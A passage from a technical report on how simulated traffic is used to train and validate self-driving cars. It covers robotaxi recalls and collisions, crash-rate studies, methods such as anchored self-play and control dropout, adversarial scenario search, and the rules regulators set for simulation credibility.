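### A hidden officer and a power cut

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in May 2026. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports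 that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

This is a failure to remember, rather than a failure to predict what someone will do. An object-level simulator that always gives the policy the officer's position would hide this failure, because the policy would never need to remember where the officer was. Gigaflow and similar systems give the policy exact lists of nearby objects, but there is no evidence that Waymo trained its response to officers this way.

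Many Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco after a power cut in December 2025, and the company temporarily suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo explained at the time that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road.

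A policy can correctly handle each junction where the traffic lights are out in simulation and still cause gridlock if hundreds of cars share a limited number of human helpers. Testing for this requires simulating the whole fleet and its support staff. Most of the simulators discussed so far control one ego vehicle in a scene that lasts a few seconds, so they could not have shown the backlog of requests for help, however realistic their traffic was.

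### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision using footage from school and vehicle cameras. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

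Waymo says its system detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before the impact (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed. If Waymo's figure is right, the car hit her with at most an eighth of the energy it would have had at 17 mph, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, and (6/17)² is about 0.12. Waymo also said its car did better than a simulated attentive human driver.

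The emergency braking seems to have worked well. It is less clear whether the car should have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph school zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. When NHTSA opened its own investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A cautious driver might have taken these as signs that a child could run out.

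Neither SHRED nor the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge covers a child who sprints out from behind a car. If hidden children almost never run out in simulation, a policy loses reward for slowing down and gains nothing from it. But Waymo has its own simulators, and nobody outside the company has shown that those simulators lack such children. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its account in March 2026, and Reuters still listed the federal investigations as open that November.

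### How people behave around driverless cars

Some of these cases depended on how people responded to a robotaxi, such as when the driver in Las Vegas stopped to let one pass. Several researchers have studied whether people treat driverless cars differently from human-driven cars.

Game theory gives a reason to expect pedestrians to take advantage of driverless cars. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car. With a human driver, the pedestrian risks meeting somebody drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If driverless cars reliably stop, that risk largely disappears, and pedestrians can step out whenever they like. The argument depends on people knowing that the car will stop, and the paper does not measure how many would behave this way.

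The results of small field experiments are mixed. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. They recorded 67 people who met it at a crossing and a traffic circle. Most noticed that the car seemed to have no driver but managed the encounter smoothly. People had trouble mainly when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to walk.

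In a Dutch study, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022, *Behavioral Adaptations of Human Drivers Interacting with Automated Vehicles*) had a person drive a car that participants believed was automated. Participants accepted smaller gaps when pulling out in front of this car than in front of an ordinary one, and left less space when moving back in after overtaking it. Positive information about the car's abilities led to closer interactions.

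The Dutch result matches the worry about people cutting in, but neither experiment took place in a city where residents meet hundreds of robotaxis every day. People may become bolder as they learn that the cars give way, or they may lose interest once the cars are no longer new. Either change would make a traffic model less accurate over time. In the earlier merging example, a fleet's operator might correctly measure that 5 drivers in 1,000 fail to yield to its cars, but a year later the rate could be 30 in 1,000 because drivers had learned that the cars always back off.

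### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual failures say little about how safe a fleet is overall. For that, researchers compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

The most detailed published comparison of this kind is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees. They examined 56.7 million driverless miles and took Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must send to NHTSA. They estimated the human rate from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and locations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common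 for Waymo than for human drivers.

A second method uses insurance claims, which don't depend on whether the police wrote a report. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers in the same areas.

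Waymo has since passed 271 million miles, and Rivers cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. In a hypothetical case where human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 3, the measured reduction would be 95%, but the data would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

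Waymo took part in all three comparisons, but its crash reports are public, so outsiders can check part of the work. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles has been falling.

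The main difficulty is choosing the right human drivers for comparison. Robotaxis stay within mapped areas and avoid some roads and weather, and their operating limits may change after each recall. A benchmark that matches the location may still include human driving in storms that kept the robotaxis parked. Differences in reporting can make Waymo look worse, since police never hear about many minor human crashes. These problems could change the size of the estimated reduction, but only a very large bias could explain an 80% or 90% drop in injury crashes.

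These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the roads they use, but much weaker evidence of how the cars handle particular situations. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that would eventually kill a road worker. The 12 citations for passing school buses and the 24 closed-lane incidents in the two recalls don't count toward the crash rate, because no collision occurred.

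Low crash rates don't show that the simulated traffic was accurate either, because Waymo also relies on supervised road testing, remote assistance and operating limits, any of which could compensate for errors in its simulators. Waymo's results also don't transfer to another company that trains its cars in a similar way.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

Recall reports explain what a car did wrong better than why its developers missed the problem. The form has a field for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones. Zoox filled it in for the Las Vegas crash but mostly repeated its description of the defect.

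Even a detailed explanation may not show which part of the system failed. In the construction-zone report published by NHTSA, Waymo says its cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, a planning error, "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks, a perception error. The remedy addressed both, so it doesn't show which was more common. When a company responds by keeping its cars off certain roads, the remedy gives no information about the software.

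Some filings clearly describe perception faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox warned that a stationary or very slow robotaxi could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Errors in how simulated people behave would not explain these faults. Simulation could still have contributed, because simulated sensor data can be cleaner than real data and hide such faults, as it did for the small car that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested.

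The Zoox crash in Las Vegas shows how many histories can lie behind one recall report. Any of these would fit the published facts:

| What may have happened before the crash | What was at fault |
|---|---|
| Zoox never simulated a car that creeps out of a driveway at that speed | The choice of test scenarios |
| Simulated cars that crept out always kept going | The model of human drivers |
| Simulated cars sometimes stopped and the robotaxi hit them, but the tests gave this little weight | The scoring or the decision to release |
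| The robotaxi avoided them because it received unrealistically clean sensor data | The simulated sensors |

Only the second row describes an error in the simulated people. To determine which row applies, an investigator would need Zoox's simulation records from before the crash, including how the simulated cars moved and how the robotaxi responded. Companies treat such records as trade secrets, and the recall report does not include them.

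The public record also leaves out simulation's successes. When a developer finds a dangerous fault in simulation and fixes it before release, the fault causes no crash or recall. Suppose one company catches 99% of its faults this way and another catches half. If the first company's software began with 50 times as many faults, both companies would release software with the same number of faults, and their recall records could look identical.

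## Which methods narrow the gap, and what do they leave open?

Some researchers try to narrow the gap between simulated and real driving by changing how the driving policy trains, so that it behaves more like a person or depends less on one kind of traffic. Others change the simulated traffic. Almost all the published evidence for these methods comes from further simulations, which may share the errors the methods are meant to correct.

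### Human driving as an anchor

Self-play gives a policy years of practice but doesn't train it to follow human conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues take those conventions from a small amount of recorded human driving. They train a neural network, the anchor, to copy human drivers. They then freeze the anchor and train a second policy by self-play, penalizing it when its actions differ from the anchor's.

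In each situation the policy reaches, the penalty is

λ · Σ h(a) · ln[h(a) / p(a)]

where h(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, p(a) is the policy's own probability for it, and λ is a weight, here 0.075. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to merge, and the anchor gives waiting a probability of 80% and pushing in 20%. If the policy pushes in 90% of the time, the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If it pushes in 40% of the time, the sum is about 0.09. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward makes up for the penalty.

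An anchor trained on 30 minutes of recordings drives badly on its own. When it controlled every vehicle in a scene, only 28% reached their destinations without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 97% for the policy trained with this anchor. The policy seems to learn to drive competently from the rewards, with the anchor mainly influencing its driving style.

The main test put each policy among replayed human traffic in 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not trained on. For comparison, the team also tested SMART, the imitation model described earlier, after further training in closed loop:

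| Training method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half of SMART's rate. Using more, up to 30 hours, made no clear difference, since the results lie within each other's margins of error.

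However, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as policies trained by self-play alone. Assuming no scene contained both a collision and a road departure, the combined failure rate fell from 2.7% to 2.1% with 30 minutes of data and to 1.8% with 3 hours. This is a much smaller improvement than the one in collisions alone.

The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the recorded data the method uses. The simulator took maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, and the policy practised for about 63 simulated years. A developer entering a new city would need those scenes as well as the half-hour of driving.

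Crashes also seem to have become less severe. With self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for an anchored policy. That is about 40 to 50 severe collisions, compared with about one. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports an average speed change of 2.1 m/s for self-play alone, but the shares it reports would require an average of at least 2.4 m/s.

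Part of the benefit may come from driving more slowly. The policy trained by self-play alone finished a drive in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored policy took 6.4. Training rewarded only arriving without a crash, and discounting made an early arrival worth more, so the unanchored policy drove faster. Cornelisse and colleagues did not compare their method with self-play that has speed limits or comfort penalties in its reward, as Gigaflow's does, so it is unclear how much the human data adds to a carefully designed reward.

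### Replayed people cannot react

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the human traffic was replayed and could not react. The replayed drivers would have moved the same way even if the anchored policy had signalled its intentions more clearly than the other policy, or had hesitated in a way that confuses people. The test measures how well a policy fits around movements that people made in response to a different car. It does not measure coordination, which needs both drivers to adjust.

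The team also trained some policies directly among replayed traffic, without self-play. These had even fewer at-fault collisions in the replay test, 0.2% to 0.3%, but collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases when copies of them drove together. The anchored policy with 30 minutes of data collided in 0.2% of cases among its copies. A policy can therefore do very well among replayed people by learning to avoid traffic that never responds, but worse when other cars respond.

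The anchored policies also struggled more in difficult encounters. They had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest interactive scenes. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because replayed cars cut in sharply and left almost no room to react. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how far any of their results carry over to real roads.

The anchor copied only the expert who drove the recording car, because the recorded paths of surrounding vehicles were noisier and the quality of their driving was unknown. Expert driving is a sensible model for the ego vehicle, but if a developer used copies of the anchored policy as simulated traffic, none of the simulated drivers would behave like a tired commuter or a teenager.

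### A larger model as the anchor

*SPACeR* uses a much stronger anchor, the reference model CAT-K, which is a version of SMART with further closed-loop training. CAT-K takes the whole scene as input, while the self-play policy takes only what is near its own vehicle. At every step, the policy receives a reward for actions to which CAT-K assigns high probability, along with a KL penalty.

SPACeR's penalty compares the probabilities in the opposite direction from the one used by Cornelisse and colleagues, which changes what it discourages most. Suppose people push into a certain gap once in 1,000 times and the policy does so half the time. The divergence is about 2.8 in SPACeR's version and about 0.7 in the other. SPACeR's version therefore gives a larger penalty for manoeuvres that people almost never make, while the other gives a larger penalty when the policy has dropped something people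 often do.

On the Waymo realism benchmark, SPACeR's anchored policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for CAT-K itself. An earlier method that used a simple copying network as its anchor scored 0.716. SPACeR's policy is also about 50 times smaller than CAT-K and ran nearly ten times as many scenarios per second, which makes it attractive as simulated traffic.

The reference model's quality may matter less than expected. When the team replaced CAT-K with a tiny model that scored only 0.636, the policy trained with it still scored 0.732. This fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a weak imitation of human driving can be enough to steer self-play away from strange conventions.

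In the main SPACeR experiment, pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded paths, so the policy learned to drive around people who did not react to it. A separate experiment trained pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, and the realism score for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 0.648 with plain self-play to 0.729. SPACeR notes that the benchmark does not check whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crossings, so a higher score is little evidence that they do.

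The team also used its simulated drivers to grade 38 driving planners. The grades agreed less closely with log-replay grades than CAT-K's did, which the team takes as a sign that its traffic is more reactive. That could be right, since log replay penalises planners for collisions that a real driver would prevent. But traffic that reacts unrealistically would also produce grades that differ from replay. To tell the two apart, the team would have to compare the grades with how the planners perform among real drivers.

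### Traffic models that do not control everyone

Anchoring changes the driving policy, whereas control dropout changes the simulated traffic. Schofield and colleagues propose control dropout to correct the bias that models like TrafficBots develop when they control every vehicle during training.

With control dropout, a road user has a 10% chance during training of following its recorded path instead of the path the model would have chosen. The others have to respond to it. If the recorded car brakes for a yellow light, the model learns from what the driver behind it actually did next.

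The researchers tried this on TrafficBots V1.5. When the ego vehicle followed its recorded path, the traffic became "confused" in 7.2% of scenarios, down from 16.7%. The realism score for the other road users shifted by an average of 0.007, down from 0.025, when the model no longer controlled the ego vehicle. However, the ordinary realism score fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655.

More than half of the confusion disappeared with control dropout, a simple change to training. But even without it, SMART was confused in only 0.6% of scenarios, so switching to SMART would have helped more. Nobody has reported whether control dropout helps other models. Schofield and colleagues also didn't train a driving policy in the improved traffic to see whether it learned to drive better.

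Control dropout works because each recorded path comes with recordings of how other people responded to it. If a developer instead gave some vehicles to an unfinished driving policy that creeps forward and stops at random, the model would have no correct responses to copy, because nobody recorded how people respond to such driving. Control dropout therefore trains a traffic model to handle an outside driver who behaves like the people in the recordings.

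*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in how traffic models improve through trial runs. Each simulated driver tries out several possible paths in a short imagined future. In the earlier system that ForSim builds on, the other cars in this future followed a single forecast, even after the driver's choice had made it out of date. ForSim updates their forecast at every step. If a simulated van tries to close a gap, the merging car can now brake or continue, and the training signal takes its response into account.

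Chen and colleagues report that this improved safety in CARLA without reducing realism or comfort. But the imagined reactions still come from a prediction model. If the model wrongly predicts that merging cars will back off, the simulated van will learn that closing the gap is safe.

### Varying the simulator at random

Developers can also accept that the simulator is wrong and use domain randomisation to keep the policy from relying on any one version of it. Gigaflow applied this method to its maps, vehicles and drivers.

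To fix the steering problems their policies first had in CARLA, Sisask and colleagues varied how vehicles responded to commands in their simulator of Tartu. Each vehicle had a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that multiplied every steering command, so a command to turn the wheels by 10 degrees might turn them by 9 or 11. Another hidden factor did the same for acceleration. The policy had no access to these values, so it had to correct its course according to where the car went.

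The team found these two factors crucial for the move to CARLA but reported no scores for versions without them. The move was also from one simulator to another, so the result shows only that small random changes can prepare a policy for unfamiliar vehicle physics.

Gigaflow also varied how vehicles respond but gave the policy each vehicle's limits. A policy with this information can adapt precisely to a truck or a small car, as long as somebody supplies the right values for the real vehicle. Hiding the values makes the policy less precise, but then nobody has to measure them.

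Hidden variation also makes a policy cautious. The Tartu simulator drew each vehicle's coefficient of friction, μ, between 0.7 and 1.3. A car can take a bend of radius r without sliding at speeds up to √(μ·g·r), where g is 9.81 m/s². On a bend with a 20-metre radius, that limit is 11.7 m/s with the least grip and 16.0 m/s with the most. At 14 m/s, half of the vehicles would slide. Because it cannot tell which vehicles have less grip, a policy penalised for leaving the road has to slow down for all of them. It still gets no practice on ice, where μ is far below 0.7.

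The choice of range matters just as much for simulated people. In the earlier merging example, pushing in gains points on average if fewer than 4 drivers in 1,000 fail to yield, and the real figure is 30. If a developer draws the figure at random between 1 and 5 for each episode, the average is 3, so pushing in gains 1 point per merge and the policy learns to do it. With a range of 1 to 30, the average is 15.5 and pushing in loses 11.5 points, so the policy learns to wait. Randomisation fixes the error only if the range extends far enough, and a developer who doesn't know the real figure can't be sure that it does. If the real figure is 1, the wide range produces a policy that waits unnecessarily.

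### Randomised traffic and a real van

The most extensive recent use of randomisation is in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulator from Applied Intuition, which later took part in SHRED. The simulator takes road maps from recordings but does not copy human driving. For each episode, it randomises vehicle sizes, how vehicles respond to the controls, reward weights and traffic density. It hides the destination from 30% of the vehicles the policy controls. It also adds scripted hazards, including parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers.

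The scripted drivers keep the policy from meeting only copies of itself. Some follow a normal, assertive or cautious version of the Intelligent Driver Model and may change style partway through an episode. Others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. A convention that works only among copies earns less reward with these drivers present, because they don't follow it.

The resulting policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's standard scenarios, against 93.8 for Gigaflow and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Wu and colleagues believe it is the first fully learned policy to lead both this benchmark and InterPlan, the set of harder scenarios. But the other cars in the nuPlan test follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was also used in the policy's training. The score is therefore good evidence that the policy drives well in that kind of traffic, but much weaker evidence that randomisation prepared it for unfamiliar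 drivers.

The scripts also limit what the randomisation can vary. TerraZero's jaywalkers appear at unpredictable places, but each one walks straight across the road to the far side and never turns back when a car is coming.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) transferred a policy from CARLA to a full-sized vehicle, a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy had learned from clean bird's-eye maps, which CARLA supplies but no real camera produces. The team therefore wrote software that labels the objects in a camera image and projects them onto the same kind of map. After about 30 minutes of calibration, a second program translates the policy's output into physical commands for the van.

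The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs without training on real roads. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The result shows that a developer can deal with differences in sensors and vehicle response separately, without retraining the policy on the road. The method does not correct how CARLA's drivers and pedestrians behave, and the three tasks required little negotiation with other people.

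### Searching for rare failures

Random variation may take a very long time to produce a combination of events that makes a good policy fail, so testers can search for one instead. In an influential example, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash.

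Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow to train attacking cars because almost every moment of driving is harmless and they learn nothing from it. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They report that the trained cars made safety tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on physical tracks, where it drove among simulated vehicles.

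Attacking cars cause far more crashes than normal traffic, so the tester has to correct for this when estimating the crash rate. Suppose drivers in the traffic model cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the search raises this to once in 10. Each crash caused by a cut-in is then weighted by 0.0001/0.1, so it counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 encounters produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 encounters. Without the search, the tester would need about 50,000 encounters to see one crash.

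The search finds the simulator's crash rate with much less computation, but it doesn't make that rate more accurate, because the calculation still depends on the traffic model's figure of one cut-in per 10,000 encounters. If real drivers cut in ten times as often, the real crash rate is ten times higher, but the search will still return one in 50,000.

A search also finds only failures that the simulator can produce. It can look for the worst moment, speed and place for a pedestrian to step out, but if simulated pedestrians cannot turn back, it cannot find a crash in which a pedestrian turns back.

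Other failures exist only in the simulator. Like a policy, a search can exploit errors in the simulated traffic, for example by causing a side-swipe with an Intelligent Driver Model car, which doesn't respond to cars in the next lane. An engineer then has to judge whether a human driver would have avoided the crash. Training the policy to avoid unrealistic crashes may make it too cautious for real traffic.

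Later researchers tried to make the attacks more useful for training. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained a "teacher" to create situations that it could drive through safely but the learning policy could not. This removes crashes that no driver could have avoided. *SAFE-SIM* (2024), by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to steer a simulated car towards a collision while keeping its movements plausible, and lets the tester influence the type of collision. Both methods produce fewer absurd attacks, but they rely on models trained on simulation and recordings to judge what is solvable or plausible.

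### The Waymo World Model

A generative world model learns how scenes look and develop, so engineers don't have to script each event. Waymo presented its version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video scenes. Waymo's version generates matching camera images and lidar data, so the company can test its whole driving system in places and weather its cars have never recorded.

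Engineers can specify how the ego vehicle drives, and the model changes the scene accordingly. They can also rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describe the weather or time of day in words. They can start from an ordinary dashcam video too. One of Waymo's example scenes has an elephant on the road.

This could be very valuable for rare sights. A developer who has no recording of an elephant can check whether the car detects the animal and stops. The elephant's exact gait hardly matters for that test, but it would matter more if the car tried to drive past.

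Waymo also describes using the model for "what if" questions, such as whether its car could safely have driven on when it gave way. The answer depends on how the model makes the other driver react. Driving on looks safe if the other driver brakes but ends in a crash if they keep coming, and the video could look equally convincing in both cases.

If engineers specify the van's path or take it from another traffic model, the world model only renders that path, including any errors in it. If they let the world model control the van, its response comes from patterns in the model's training videos and driving data. Those show what people did, but seldom what the same person would have done if the car had driven on.

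No published test appears to show that the people the model generates react realistically. Waymo is unusually well placed to run one, because its driverless cars have recorded many encounters with the public. It could hold back a few thousand recorded merges from training, give the model the opening seconds and the real path of the Waymo car, and compare how often generated and real drivers yield. This would test reactions to manoeuvres that Waymo's cars already make, but not to ones they have never tried.

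### Sending road failures back to the simulator

Real driving can correct a simulator in ways that more simulation cannot. When a car makes a mistake on the road, engineers can rebuild the scene, confirm that the simulated car makes the same mistake, and create versions with different speeds and distances. They then change the software until it handles every version, and keep the scenes as a permanent test. Waymo described such a loop in 2025. Its Critic model picks out poor driving from the fleet's recordings, and the company trains on improved versions of those drives.

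The loop adds information that simulated driving could not supply, and it can work quickly. Zoox took two days to find the speeds at which its Las Vegas fault occurred. When a fault is common, developers may learn enough from the first few incidents to remove most of the danger.

Rare faults are much harder to remove this way. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 different faults, and each causes one incident per 100 million miles. Together they cause an incident every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, about 100 incidents will have revealed about 95 of the faults. Fixing all of those perfectly would lower the incident rate by less than 10%. If a single fault had caused all 100 incidents, fixing it would have lowered the rate to zero.

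Engineers can improve these odds by learning from near misses and by treating each incident as an example of a wider class. If a car misjudged a towed pickup, they can train its software on simulated towed vans, trailers and boats. How much this helps depends on whether they identify the right class. If the error occurred because the software was designed or trained to predict that vehicles always move in the direction they face, training it on more towed vehicles would leave it unprepared for a car sliding sideways on ice.

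A reconstructed scene also contains only one set of human reactions, so engineers need a traffic model to predict how people would respond to the updated software. If the robotaxi in the Las Vegas crash had braked earlier, the other driver might still have stopped, or might have taken the chance to pull out.

The fix therefore has to be tested in a simulator that may have missed the original fault, and then be shown to work on the road. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company's first fix, though not always because of the original fault.

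## When do simulated results count as evidence of safety?

Engineers can decide for themselves when a simulated test is good enough to guide their work. To get a vehicle approved, they may also have to persuade a regulator that the simulator is accurate enough to support the claim they base on it. The official rules for this cover sensors, physics and record-keeping in detail, but include very little about simulated people.

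### What regulators ask for

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As originally adopted, it lets a manufacturer support its application with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The EU has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026.

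On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation of their kind. The rules have two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, Canada and China, but takes effect only in countries that write it into their own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

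Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation as a "safety assurance" approach, which relies on audited safety management instead of explicit performance limits. Manufacturers have to combine simulation with track tests and real-world driving. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A UNECE proposal from June 2026 would also require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits.

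Much of the practical detail is unsettled. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was a draft due for further work in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a driving system before it goes into service, but it can investigate and seek a recall once cars are on the road. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. In July 2026, the agency asked for comments on which topics updated guidance should cover (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

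California requires separate Department of Motor Vehicles permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under rules dating from 2018, the company itself certifies that it has tested its cars in controlled conditions resembling the places where they will drive. The department can later restrict a permit, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. An EU authority, by contrast, must examine the case for trusting the simulator before it grants approval.

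### A credibility assessment, step by step

The procedure in the EU regulation is called a credibility assessment. For example, a manufacturer that wants to use simulated merges as part of its evidence has to set out its case in a document called a simulation handbook.

To set the scope of the assessment, the manufacturer first states what the test is meant to show and lists the situations in which it has checked the simulator, along with their limits. For example, it might list merges between 40 and 100 km/h, in dry weather, among cars and trucks. The assessment then defines the range of conditions in which simulated results can support the application, which in this case would exclude a merge on an icy road.

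If the manufacturer uses the Intelligent Driver Model to control the surrounding cars, it has to justify that assumption and explain how it limits the results. To do so honestly, it would have to state in the handbook that these cars ignore vehicles in the next lane. It also has to show that the remaining difference between simulation and reality is small enough for the purpose of the test.

The manufacturer then checks the program for coding and numerical errors and runs a sensitivity analysis to find out which settings affect the results most. This analysis could expose the flaw in the earlier merging example. If the share of drivers who fail to yield rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the average result of pushing in falls from +3 points to −1. An engineer would then know that the safety claim depends on the share of drivers who fail to yield, and that somebody has to measure it.

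Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses what to measure, such as positions and speeds over time, how often the sensors detect an object, or when a car starts to brake. It also sets the threshold for acceptable agreement. The regulation lets it validate individual parts of the simulator, the whole system, or both.

The manufacturer also has to estimate how uncertain the results are and add safety margins where necessary. The regulation separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce only the second. Whether the next driver yields is partly a matter of chance, but the manufacturer could measure how often drivers yield. If it observes 300 real merges and every driver yields, the true rate at which drivers fail to yield could still be as high as 10 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Pushing in stops being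 worthwhile when that rate reaches 4 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 750 merges in which every driver yields.

Finally, the manufacturer has to store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the application and keep a record linking each result to its version. If the simulator uses random numbers, the manufacturer must also be able to repeat a run exactly. An authority can use these records to find out which results a software change affects, but not whether drivers have since become bolder around robotaxis.

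### What the rules require of simulated people

The EU's credibility rules mention "road user interaction" only in brackets, as one part of the simulated environment that a manufacturer may validate. They don't specify how many human reactions to collect, which measure to use, or whether the recordings must include reactions to a driverless car. They define open-loop and closed-loop testing but don't require either, and they classify interaction with recorded traffic as open-loop, as Waymo does.

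The compulsory physical tests don't fill this gap. On the track, a pedestrian target crosses in front of the car at 5 km/h and a cyclist target at 15 km/h. These tests can show whether the car detects a person and brakes, but the targets don't react to the car as a person might, for example by hesitating. The authority can add scenarios and vary the settings. Other tests take place in real traffic, where people do react, but a few drives would include too few tight merges to measure how often drivers refuse to yield.

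ISO/PAS 34506, an international specification published in October 2026, has a similar limit. It provides a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, including closed-loop ones, but according to its summary it does not cover the validation of individual simulation models (ISO, 2026). A manufacturer would therefore need another method to show that its model of pedestrians is realistic.

A careful authority could still use the general requirements to ask difficult questions. Human behaviour affects the result of a merge, so the manufacturer should have to account for that behaviour in its assumptions, sensitivity analysis and uncertainty estimate. The regulation also recommends comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Running the same driving policy in several kinds of simulated traffic would do this, and experiments by Distelzweig and colleagues showed that the results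 can differ greatly.

### Unknown hazards and ISO 21448

A credibility assessment can only cover situations that somebody has thought to include. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a robotaxi that confidently predicts that a creeping car will keep going may be working exactly as designed. The EU regulation covers this kind of hazard under "operational safety".

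ISO 21448 divides situations into four groups and asks developers to treat them differently:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the system handles them | Change the system or limit its use, then test it again |
| Unknown | No action until somebody finds them | Search for them and estimate the remaining risk |

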